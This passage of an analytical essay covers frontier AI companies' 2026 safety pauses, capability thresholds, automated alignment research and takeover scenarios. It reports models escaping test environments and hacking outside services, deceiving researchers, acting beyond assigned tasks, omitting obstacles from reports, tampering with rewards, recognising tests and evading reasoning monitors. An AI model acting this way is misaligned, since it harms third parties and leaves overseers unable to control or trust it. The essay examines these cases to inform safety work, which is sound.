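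Sixty-five years without a larger bomb show that people do not quickly build every possible weapon, but they are much weaker evidence that no one will ever build a larger one. Suppose the chance of someone exploding a larger bomb had been the same every year. At 4.5% a year, the chance of 65 years without one would have been only about 5%, so the yearly chance was probably lower. But at 1% a year, the chance of 65 years without one would have been 52%. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether the yearly chance is 1% or zero, although at 1% somebody would almost certainly explode a larger bomb within a thousand years.

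Grace thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure as unlimited, and any restraint that cannot last forever as worthless. A ban that lasted only twenty years could still give researchers that time to make the next system safer. How much a temporary limit achieves also depends on what happens when someone breaks it. The norm against gene-editing children survived He Jiankui's experiment because the experiment directly affected only three children, and China could punish him afterwards. A single escaped mirror bacterium, or a single AI system able to take control from people, might leave nobody able to punish those responsible.

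## What AI companies did when they reached their own limits

Several AI companies have tried to act before a disaster by setting capability thresholds in their safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into well-defended computers unaided, at which a company promises to add safeguards or halt work. The company tests its models to judge whether they have reached that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features such policies share, a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections against it are ready.

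OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. With a Critical model, it must also reduce the risk during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the rules call for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. A company can specify safeguards faster than it can build and test them, so the halt could be short.

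A group of OpenAI's leaders oversees the framework, and the company can rewrite it. Outsiders therefore have to trust OpenAI to recognise when a model has crossed a threshold, and to follow the rule even when that becomes expensive.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

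Anthropic could always revise the policy containing its pledge to pause, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. On 24 February 2026, it dropped the pledge. The new version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (2026), has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on disclosure, with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", regular "Risk Reports" and rules for outside review of those reports.

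Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Supporters of the change inside the company also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. Competition is another argument for the new condition, because a careful company that stops alone leaves the frontier to companies that may be less careful.

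A significant lead is rare when the top companies are only weeks apart. A promise that applies only to a company well ahead of its rivals therefore does not apply in a close race, when developers have the most reason to cut precautions.

A promise to hold back as long as rivals do could help in a stag hunt, because it would give each side a reason to trust the other. But a condition based on the size of a company's lead releases the company whenever a rival is close, even if that rival is being careful.

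GovAI points out that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A change at one company could therefore affect what legislators later ask of its rivals. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to slow down before it knew whether any of its models was Critical. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then let each kind of job resume only after checking that kind separately.

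It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The company announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued.

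Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. Eleven days later, many Astra jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety research into the new, more secure environments first.

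OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the models it monitors. Such figures are rare for safeguards. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. With 20% added, a job that cost $100 would cost $120, an efficiency of about 83%. That is not far from the 10% gap that Christiano thought manageable. However, the estimate leaves out lost time, and OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays" to its research but did not quantify them.

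OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model and declared the safeguards good enough for release. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cyber work, and planned to include more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some that had nothing to do with security.

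OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of whether the models could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In another test, researchers gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so these results do not show how much the extra weeks helped.

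The threshold had most of its effect before OpenAI formally applied it. OpenAI stopped some of the work because of an uncertain result on 7 August. It stopped nothing more after the official finding on 1 September, because it had already approved its own safeguards. Acting early was sensible, since waiting for proof would have left weaker security in place for longer. But OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were sufficient.

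By November, a Critical rating was no longer unusual. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, also rated Critical, to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers at half the price of its predecessor. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November with the same rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two more Critical models came out on 17 November. OpenAI could reuse the safeguards it had built for Astra, so reaching the threshold again did not require another long delay. The framework is supposed to operate this way, but it means the safeguards now have to work for many more models and users.

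### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

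The company did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For three weeks, rivals had no public announcement that training had resumed. Outsiders also had trouble checking the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

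In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that the model had not followed instructions in tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authority and at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope. This fits Wei Dai's point that a careful developer has to establish alignment again after every redesign.

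OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks later, and it was better at attacking software. In a test using recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI compensated by setting tighter limits on cyber requests, and accepted that the new model would be less useful for permitted security work. This loss of usefulness is an example of an alignment tax.

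The other safety results were mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had met when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because it reported poorly to users, and the model it released still had this problem to some degree. GPT-6.2 may be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, since the comparison is with GPT-6.

GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading and concludes that merely matching an earlier model's scores amounts to a decline. If models behave well because they recognise a test, capability thresholds and alignment tests both become less reliable.

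### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic interrupted some of its work well before its security incidents became public. In February, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze changes for about a month to its reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and scoring systems used in training. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of those in use. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

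Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real but flawed environments, where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This suggests that the April freeze dealt with a real source of danger, although the experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed environments than ordinary training would.

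On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside evaluations. A test environment that should have been closed had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had looked for such incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. It then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

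No capability threshold caused these halts. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including one where the assigned task has no permitted solution. A policy that depends on test results cannot stop a company from releasing a model whose faults the tests miss.

These were the main halts at the two companies in 2026.

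| Company and trigger | What stopped | For how long | What resumed, and with which safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: flawed training tasks | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Changes resumed after a full overhaul, with new certification for every repaired environment |
| OpenAI, July: the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Training resumed with stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
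| Anthropic, July: access to real systems | Outside cyber evaluations and, briefly, internal ones | Less than five weeks after disclosure | Evaluations resumed with stricter isolation and real-time monitoring |
| Anthropic, July: the same incidents | Riskier training environments | Several weeks, with some still closed on 31 August | Most training resumed, with a new detector for escape attempts |
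| OpenAI, 7 August: a possible Critical rating | Astra work below the new security standard | Different for each job, with many still waiting on 18 August | Jobs resumed as they met the standard, with monitoring of all tool use |
| OpenAI, 20 September: a model reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Both resumed after repairs, with no internet access for training |
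| OpenAI, late September: poor test results | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that model | GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later, with tighter cyber limits |

### Can companies resist the pressure?

The pessimistic reading is that the companies quickly put competition ahead of caution. Most of the work resumed within weeks, OpenAI soon replaced the model it had shelved, and Anthropic gave up its pledge because it did not want to stop while others continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that nothing guaranteed either company would give itself enough time, and that market pressure would affect how long the restraint lasted. OpenAI was under strong market pressure when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

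Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that the aim is to take as long as needed to meet a reasonable safety standard. She is right that a short halt is not necessarily a failure, since a longer one adds nothing once the problem is fixed. But OpenAI had strengthened its research environments before it restarted the large run on 28 August, and another model still got onto the internet about three weeks later, so at least one of the restarts seems to have come too early.

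The halts refute the strongest claim about competition, that no developer will ever give up time while rivals are close. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, that is about one point of progress. A company that stopped all progress for that long could lose the lead, although OpenAI lost less than a point because its other work continued.

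However, both companies restricted training that summer, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by acting alone. Each had also had an incident, so we can't tell whether either company's restraint encouraged the other's. Both had selfish reasons to stop too. Hacking other organisations can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and a model that can escape from a test might also damage its developer's systems. Carlsmith thought ordinary commercial forces like these might keep companies fairly careful, but such forces are weaker when a danger has not yet hurt anyone.

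The most relevant case for dangers of that kind is OpenAI's decision on 7 August to pause some work because of what Astra might be able to do. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and it came just after an embarrassing attack had made security urgent. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have acted on the same test result without the attack.

The companies do not claim that acting alone is enough. Anthropic distinguishes slowing one company from slowing the whole field, and wants a lawful, verifiable way to slow the field as soon as possible. This may be sincere, but a rule that binds everyone is also in the company's own interest, as in the race model.

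Every problem that ended a pause in 2026 had a partial remedy that engineers could put in place within weeks. A company that found a dangerous fault it didn't know how to fix would face a much harder choice, because rivals would overtake it while it waited. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required the company to keep waiting, but its current policy would require this only if the company had a significant lead.

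## Whether safe AI could end the danger from unsafe AI

A company that finds a fault it does not know how to fix could use the AI systems it already trusts to work on it. If that succeeded every time, each generation of AI would make the next one safe, and careful developers would never have to wait long. Safe systems might also defend the world against unsafe ones, or one developer might use a safe system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

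### Each generation aligns the next

Carlsmith uses two quantities to describe the first possibility. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. Development stays safe as long as the capability frontier is within the safety range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime (safety research) and a weak torch for spotting it (risk evaluation), and they can stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

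Suppose that a developer's frontier rises by *f* points a year and the top of its safety range by *r* points, and that the range starts *m* points ahead. After *t* years, the remaining margin is

*m* + (*r* − *f*)*t*

Suppose the frontier rises by *f* points a year, the safe range rises by *r*, and the starting margin is *m*. If *r* is at least as large as *f*, the margin never runs out. If *r* is smaller, it runs out after *m*/(*f* − *r*) years. For example, suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year, as on Epoch's index, while the range rises by 10. A developer with a starting margin of 10 points then has two and a half years before it must slow its frontier to 10 points a year or leave the safe range. A larger starting margin only delays this, so in the long run the range has to grow at least as fast as the frontier.

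Real capability has many dimensions, and Carlsmith presents this as a toy model. He also points out that a developer who could build a system safely may still choose an unsafe method.

AI can raise both *r* and *f*, so its net effect depends on which it raises more. Frontier models already help to build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether they can help as much with alignment research. Suppose that people still have to do 20% of alignment research, because somebody must judge whether a result is right, but only 5% of capability research, where a test score is often enough to judge a result. If AI did everything else instantly, capability research would become 20 times as fast and alignment research only five times as fast.

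Christiano defended the hopeful view in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list. Yudkowsky had argued that developers must get alignment right the first time they build a system able to kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Christiano accepted that such a failure would be final but thought people could learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand. He expected those systems to speed up alignment research and convincingly demonstrate the danger, so that no single action would have to save the world.

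The plan to automate alignment research requires a period when AI can help greatly with alignment but can't yet overpower people. Carlsmith thinks there may be such a period, though perhaps a short one, and that it would be an especially good time to slow down. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he says the plan has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways.

An AI system that does research might have a subtle bias and pass it on to a successor that is better at hiding it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which developers first confirm that their AI researchers are not scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A system could pass that check and still misbehave in isolated ways, such as exploiting flaws in how people score its work.

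### What automated researchers have achieved so far

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in small open models. Five instances of Claude worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the resulting score to plan its next attempt.

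The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result each method closed. If a model scored 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards on a test with a maximum of 1, the method closed half the gap. The researchers combined three to five such tests, and a method got credit only if it improved the result on every one. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test the AI researchers had never seen. The selected methods still worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

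Chen and his colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop their methods. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Starting the AI researchers from a human idea did not improve their results.

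The comparison favoured the AI, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not see their results and try again, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. The experiment is stronger evidence for the value of cheap repetition than for better judgement by the AI. Running an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

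The methods may also have made the models less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

A smaller experiment came closer to one generation of AI aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were only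 two points apart in capability on Epoch's index.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and the other on detecting when data differ from what a model was trained on. For each question, an AI agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus chips for experiments, to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave one of the AI-written papers a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

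The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their scientific judgement was poor. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as general findings. AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

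Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Stronger models have also come out since. But the contrast between the studies is informative because both used Claude Opus 4.8, which did well when it had a score to improve and badly when it had to decide what would count as progress.

Researchers can build a test for a known fault, but a stronger model may have faults that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic's pre-release checks missed serious misbehaviour in 2026, and the company says the most worrying behaviour remains hard to identify before release. A developer can therefore be wrong about how capable a model it can build safely. Faults that appear only after a model has worked for days are also slow to study, which is why Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

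Poor judgement would also slow capability research if that research depends on open-ended questions, but Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of it does. If developers can make most of their progress by improving known scores, AI will raise *f* sooner than *r*.

The AI researchers also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually, an AI researcher had rerun the same method to get a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on whether a suspicious attempt was cheating, so the supervisor might share the researcher's blind spots. Another study from Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

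Even if all of this went well, it would protect only against systems whose developers used the methods, because each developer has its own safety range. Publishing the methods would help if other developers wanted to use them, and a remedy that needs only 2,400 examples might take them few resources to apply. Publication would not help with someone who wants a system without restrictions, and partial use of the methods could raise the total risk by making a dangerous system just safe enough to sell.

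### Safe systems as a defence

Safe AI could protect people even from developers who refuse to use it. Whether it would be enough depends on the balance of offence and defence. If stopping an attack takes *k* times the resources used to mount it, defenders need at least *k* times the attackers' resources. For example, if safe systems control 99% of the world's computing power and unsafe ones control 1%, the defence holds as long as *k* is no more than 99.

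Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky relied partly on this advantage. He expected aligned systems to take most of the opportunities an unaligned one would need to grow explosively. For example, a rogue trading system would be less able to get rich in a market full of equally clever competitors. This is plausible where influence comes from steady competition, but the value of *k* varies greatly between kinds of attack.

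In cybersecurity, AI could eventually favour defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker's AI has a 50% chance of finding each one. Before the attack, the defenders' AI has a chance *d* of finding and repairing each flaw. If these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker finds no way in is

(1 − 0.5 × (1 − *d*))^100

| Chance that defenders repair each flaw first | Average number of flaws the attacker can use | Chance that the attacker finds no way in |
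|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Repairing 90% of a program's flaws achieves almost nothing, because an attacker needs only one. But if AI lets defenders find nearly all of them, security improves greatly. Defenders can also search a program for flaws before releasing it, and for some programs they can prove mathematically that certain kinds of flaw are absent.

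The calculation assumes that everyone installs the repairs and nobody adds new flaws. But programmers write new code every day, and hospitals and factories may run old software for years. Publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was, and GPT-6.2 Astra's success with recently disclosed browser flaws suggests that owners will have less and less time to install it. Over a transition of several years, AI could make cyber attacks worse before it makes them rarer.

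Biological defence is much slower. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and companies designed vaccines within weeks. The first approval in Britain based on large trials came in December. AI can shorten the design stage, but design was already a small part of the delay. Testing, manufacturing and delivering a vaccine take time in the physical world.

An engineered disease could spread widely within 100 days. If it began with 100 infected people and infections doubled every five days, they would reach about 105 million by then. People's precautions would slow the spread, but even a vaccine ready in 100 days would arrive too late for many people.

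Other defences work against many diseases, so people can prepare them without knowing which pathogen is coming. These include good masks, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Companies that make DNA can also refuse suspicious orders. AI could improve all of these defences, but somebody would still have to pay for them and install them before an attack, and a better mask design does not ensure that a government will buy enough masks.

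In every field, the defenders' systems also have to keep up with the strongest unsafe ones. If safe AI falls several generations behind, running more copies of it may not make up the difference. Defence can therefore give people time to make stronger AI safe, but the defence itself depends on that work succeeding.

### One system that stops all the others

If defences cannot stop every unsafe system, a developer might use a safe one to keep anyone from building an unsafe one. Yudkowsky calls such an intervention a pivotal act, and it has to change the situation for a long time. He does not count bombing every chip factory, because within a generation people would rebuild the factories, or better algorithms would make the old chips sufficient.

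His usual example is an AI that builds microscopic machines to melt the specialised chips used for AI. He admits that this is unrealistic and uses it to show roughly how much power the task would take. The idea is to build a minimal system that carries out a single limited task, without having to understand all of human values or run the world, so that people have time to solve the harder problems.

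Even a minimal system would have to be extremely powerful, because it would have to overcome governments and companies that wanted to keep their chips. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2022 that any system able to perform a pivotal act would be powerful enough to be dangerous. The developer would therefore have to align a dangerous system before gaining the extra time that was supposed to make alignment easier.

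Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system is misaligned and causes a catastrophe, and, if it is aligned, a 20% chance that using it starts a catastrophic war. The total risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, so the attempt makes sense only if the risk without it is higher. Yudkowsky thinks it is much higher. Carlsmith quotes him as willing to accept a system with almost a 50% chance of killing over a billion people if it performed the necessary task. Carlsmith dislikes the idea of pivotal acts partly because it tends to come with the assumption that doom is the default. He also thinks that looking for one decisive act can mislead people about what kind of improvements they need, since many smaller ones, by many people and AI systems, might achieve the same result.

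War is a serious risk because other states could not know that the developer would stop at destroying chips. Christiano argued that the power to impose such a limit would also let a laboratory dictate a new world order, and that governments would be right to see this as a threat to their existence. Governments might attack the laboratory's data centres before it could act. Expecting a pivotal act could also intensify the race, since each side would fear that whoever finished first would destroy the others' work.

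A developer could also be wrong about whether its system is safe. The developer most willing to disable its rivals may be the one that has most overestimated its own system's safety, as in the unilateralist's curse. If it did so, nobody else would have a comparable system with which to correct the mistake.

The third objection is that enforcing the ban could lead to tyranny. To make the ban last, the developer or a government would have to find and stop secret AI projects worldwide for as long as the danger continued. It could use the same surveillance and force against political opponents. Such an authority would be a singleton, so no outside power could remove it if it broke its promises. A coalition with limited powers would be less frightening, but its member states would first have to agree on those limits, perhaps with AI helping to check compliance.

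### What might happen if nobody takes control

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, worries that humanity could solve alignment and die anyway. He expects the first systems with human-level general ability to be built to follow their owners' orders, because this is easier than aligning them with everyone's values and because the owners like power. He doubts that the owners would use them for a "pivotal act", one that stops anyone else from building unsafe AI. Early systems would have to use ordinary methods such as hacking rival projects, which could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

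More and more actors would then acquire obedient systems that can improve themselves. Eventually, one actor might order its system to hide, build its own factories, grow stronger and attack. If the first attacker usually wins, everyone has a reason to strike first. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by a growing number of players.

A growing number of actors can make a first strike more likely even if none of them becomes more aggressive. Suppose each actor values lasting peace at 0.8, suffering someone else's first strike at 0, and striking first at 0.5 because the strike might fail. If *q* is the chance that someone else will strike, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *q*), so an actor should wait only if *q* is below 37.5%. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of striking, *q* is 37% with nine rivals and 40% with ten, so adding the tenth makes striking first the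 better choice even for an actor that would have preferred peace.

One reader objected that Herd's premises conflict. If a first strike would defeat everyone else and prevent new challengers, it is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts cannot be too difficult. The premises can still be consistent if a strike is possible but so destructive that careful owners keep putting it off, and a reckless owner eventually launches one. Another objection is that few kinds of attack may favour the attacker as much as Herd assumes, although engineered disease might. Owners would also have very capable advisers, which could warn them that a war would ruin everybody.

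Herd takes some comfort from the nuclear standoff, which nine states have so far survived. He thinks the world could live with a handful of governments each controlling such a system, though not indefinitely. His main hope is that the first owners will be frightened enough to agree on a ban, use their systems to enforce it and share the benefits widely. Safe AI would then help to keep the peace, but only after its owners had agreed not to compete.

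### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control even if nobody attacks and no AI system schemes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI could do almost every job better and more cheaply, institutions would lose much of their reason to look after people.

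People as a whole could steadily lose influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked and each owner made sensible decisions. Competition would drive this, because a company that keeps people in charge of choosing investments and suppliers may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the loss of influence harder to reverse.

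The loss might be hard to notice because people could remain well off. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while workers' share of its output falls from 60% to 6%. Their total wages would stay the same. In a worse case, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, making basic necessities too expensive for many.

Earlier automation gives this forecast little support, since the share of American income paid to workers has stayed close to 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced people in particular tasks and left them other work, whereas AI might replace them in nearly all intellectual work. Citizens could still vote for taxes on AI companies or own shares in them. Norway remains a democracy despite its large oil revenues, which suggests that a state with another source of income does not always neglect its people. But Norway was a democracy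 before it found oil, and its government still needs human workers and officials.

A slow loss of control would leave time to respond, but the usual means of responding, such as strikes, consumer pressure and elections, might weaken during that time. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. A company that wanted to keep people in charge would still need some assurance that its competitors would do the same.

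## When coordination has to take over from technical work

Even a company that had solved alignment would need assurance about its rivals, because they could still build something dangerous. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) describes solving alignment as "delaying the inevitable", because the world would still have to coordinate before the next destructive invention. He still thinks alignment work is very valuable.

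Christiano uses "coordination" to mean institutions under which nobody builds a technology that could destroy the world, even if building it has become easy. He once gave the example of a single agency that controls every advanced chip factory and data centre. He argued that the agency would mostly have to watch for groups of hundreds of people, because a smaller group could not build a rival chip industry. Several readers thought this sounded like a dictatorship, and one asked how anyone could remove the agency from power. Christiano answered that he was describing a possibility, not recommending it.

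### What alignment is worth if another hazard follows

Christiano gave a crude model of the problem in an exchange with Wei Dai. Let *P*₁ be the chance that the world coordinates before anyone can build AI that would be catastrophic without alignment. Let *P*₂ be the chance that it coordinates before the next hazard of that kind. If the world coordinates before dangerous AI arrives, it is safe whether or not anyone has solved alignment. Alignment therefore matters only in the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − *P*₁.

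If AI is the last great hazard, solving alignment saves the world in all of those cases, so it is worth 1 − *P*₁. If another hazard follows, solving alignment saves the world only when people use the extra time to coordinate, so it is worth *P*₂ − *P*₁.

Suppose *P*₁ is 0.2. Alignment is then worth 0.8 if there is no later hazard. If there is a later hazard and *P*₂ is 0.6, alignment is worth 0.4, or half as much. If *P*₂ is only 0.3, it is worth 0.1, an eighth as much. Christiano argued that a later hazard reduces this value by at most half, because he thought a world that fails to coordinate before dangerous AI still has at least an even chance of doing so before the next hazard.

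He admitted that even a smaller loss could make other uses of the same money look better. One more quantity allows a comparison with work on coordination. Let *a* be the chance that researchers solve alignment in time. The world is safe if it coordinates early, or if researchers solve alignment and the world then coordinates late. The chance of safety is

*P*₁ + *a*(*P*₂ − *P*₁)

With *P*₁ at 0.2, this gives the following results.

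| *P*₂ | *a* | Chance of safety | Gain from raising *a* by 0.1 | Gain from raising *P*₂ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Better alignment helps more than better coordination only when *a* is below *P*₂ − *P*₁. Above that point, later coordination limits the outcome more than alignment does. Progress in alignment makes later coordination more important because it raises the chance that the world survives long enough to need it.

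This assumes that the two improvements are equally hard and that neither affects the other. Christiano doubted that a controlling agency could remain stable without much better alignment, so some technical work would raise *P*₂ too.

### Why Wei Dai expected less

Wei Dai thought a 50% estimate for later coordination was far too high. He read Christiano's argument as showing only that AI could help people coordinate about as much as it helps them invent destructive technologies. In that case, AI would speed up both without changing which is likely to come first.

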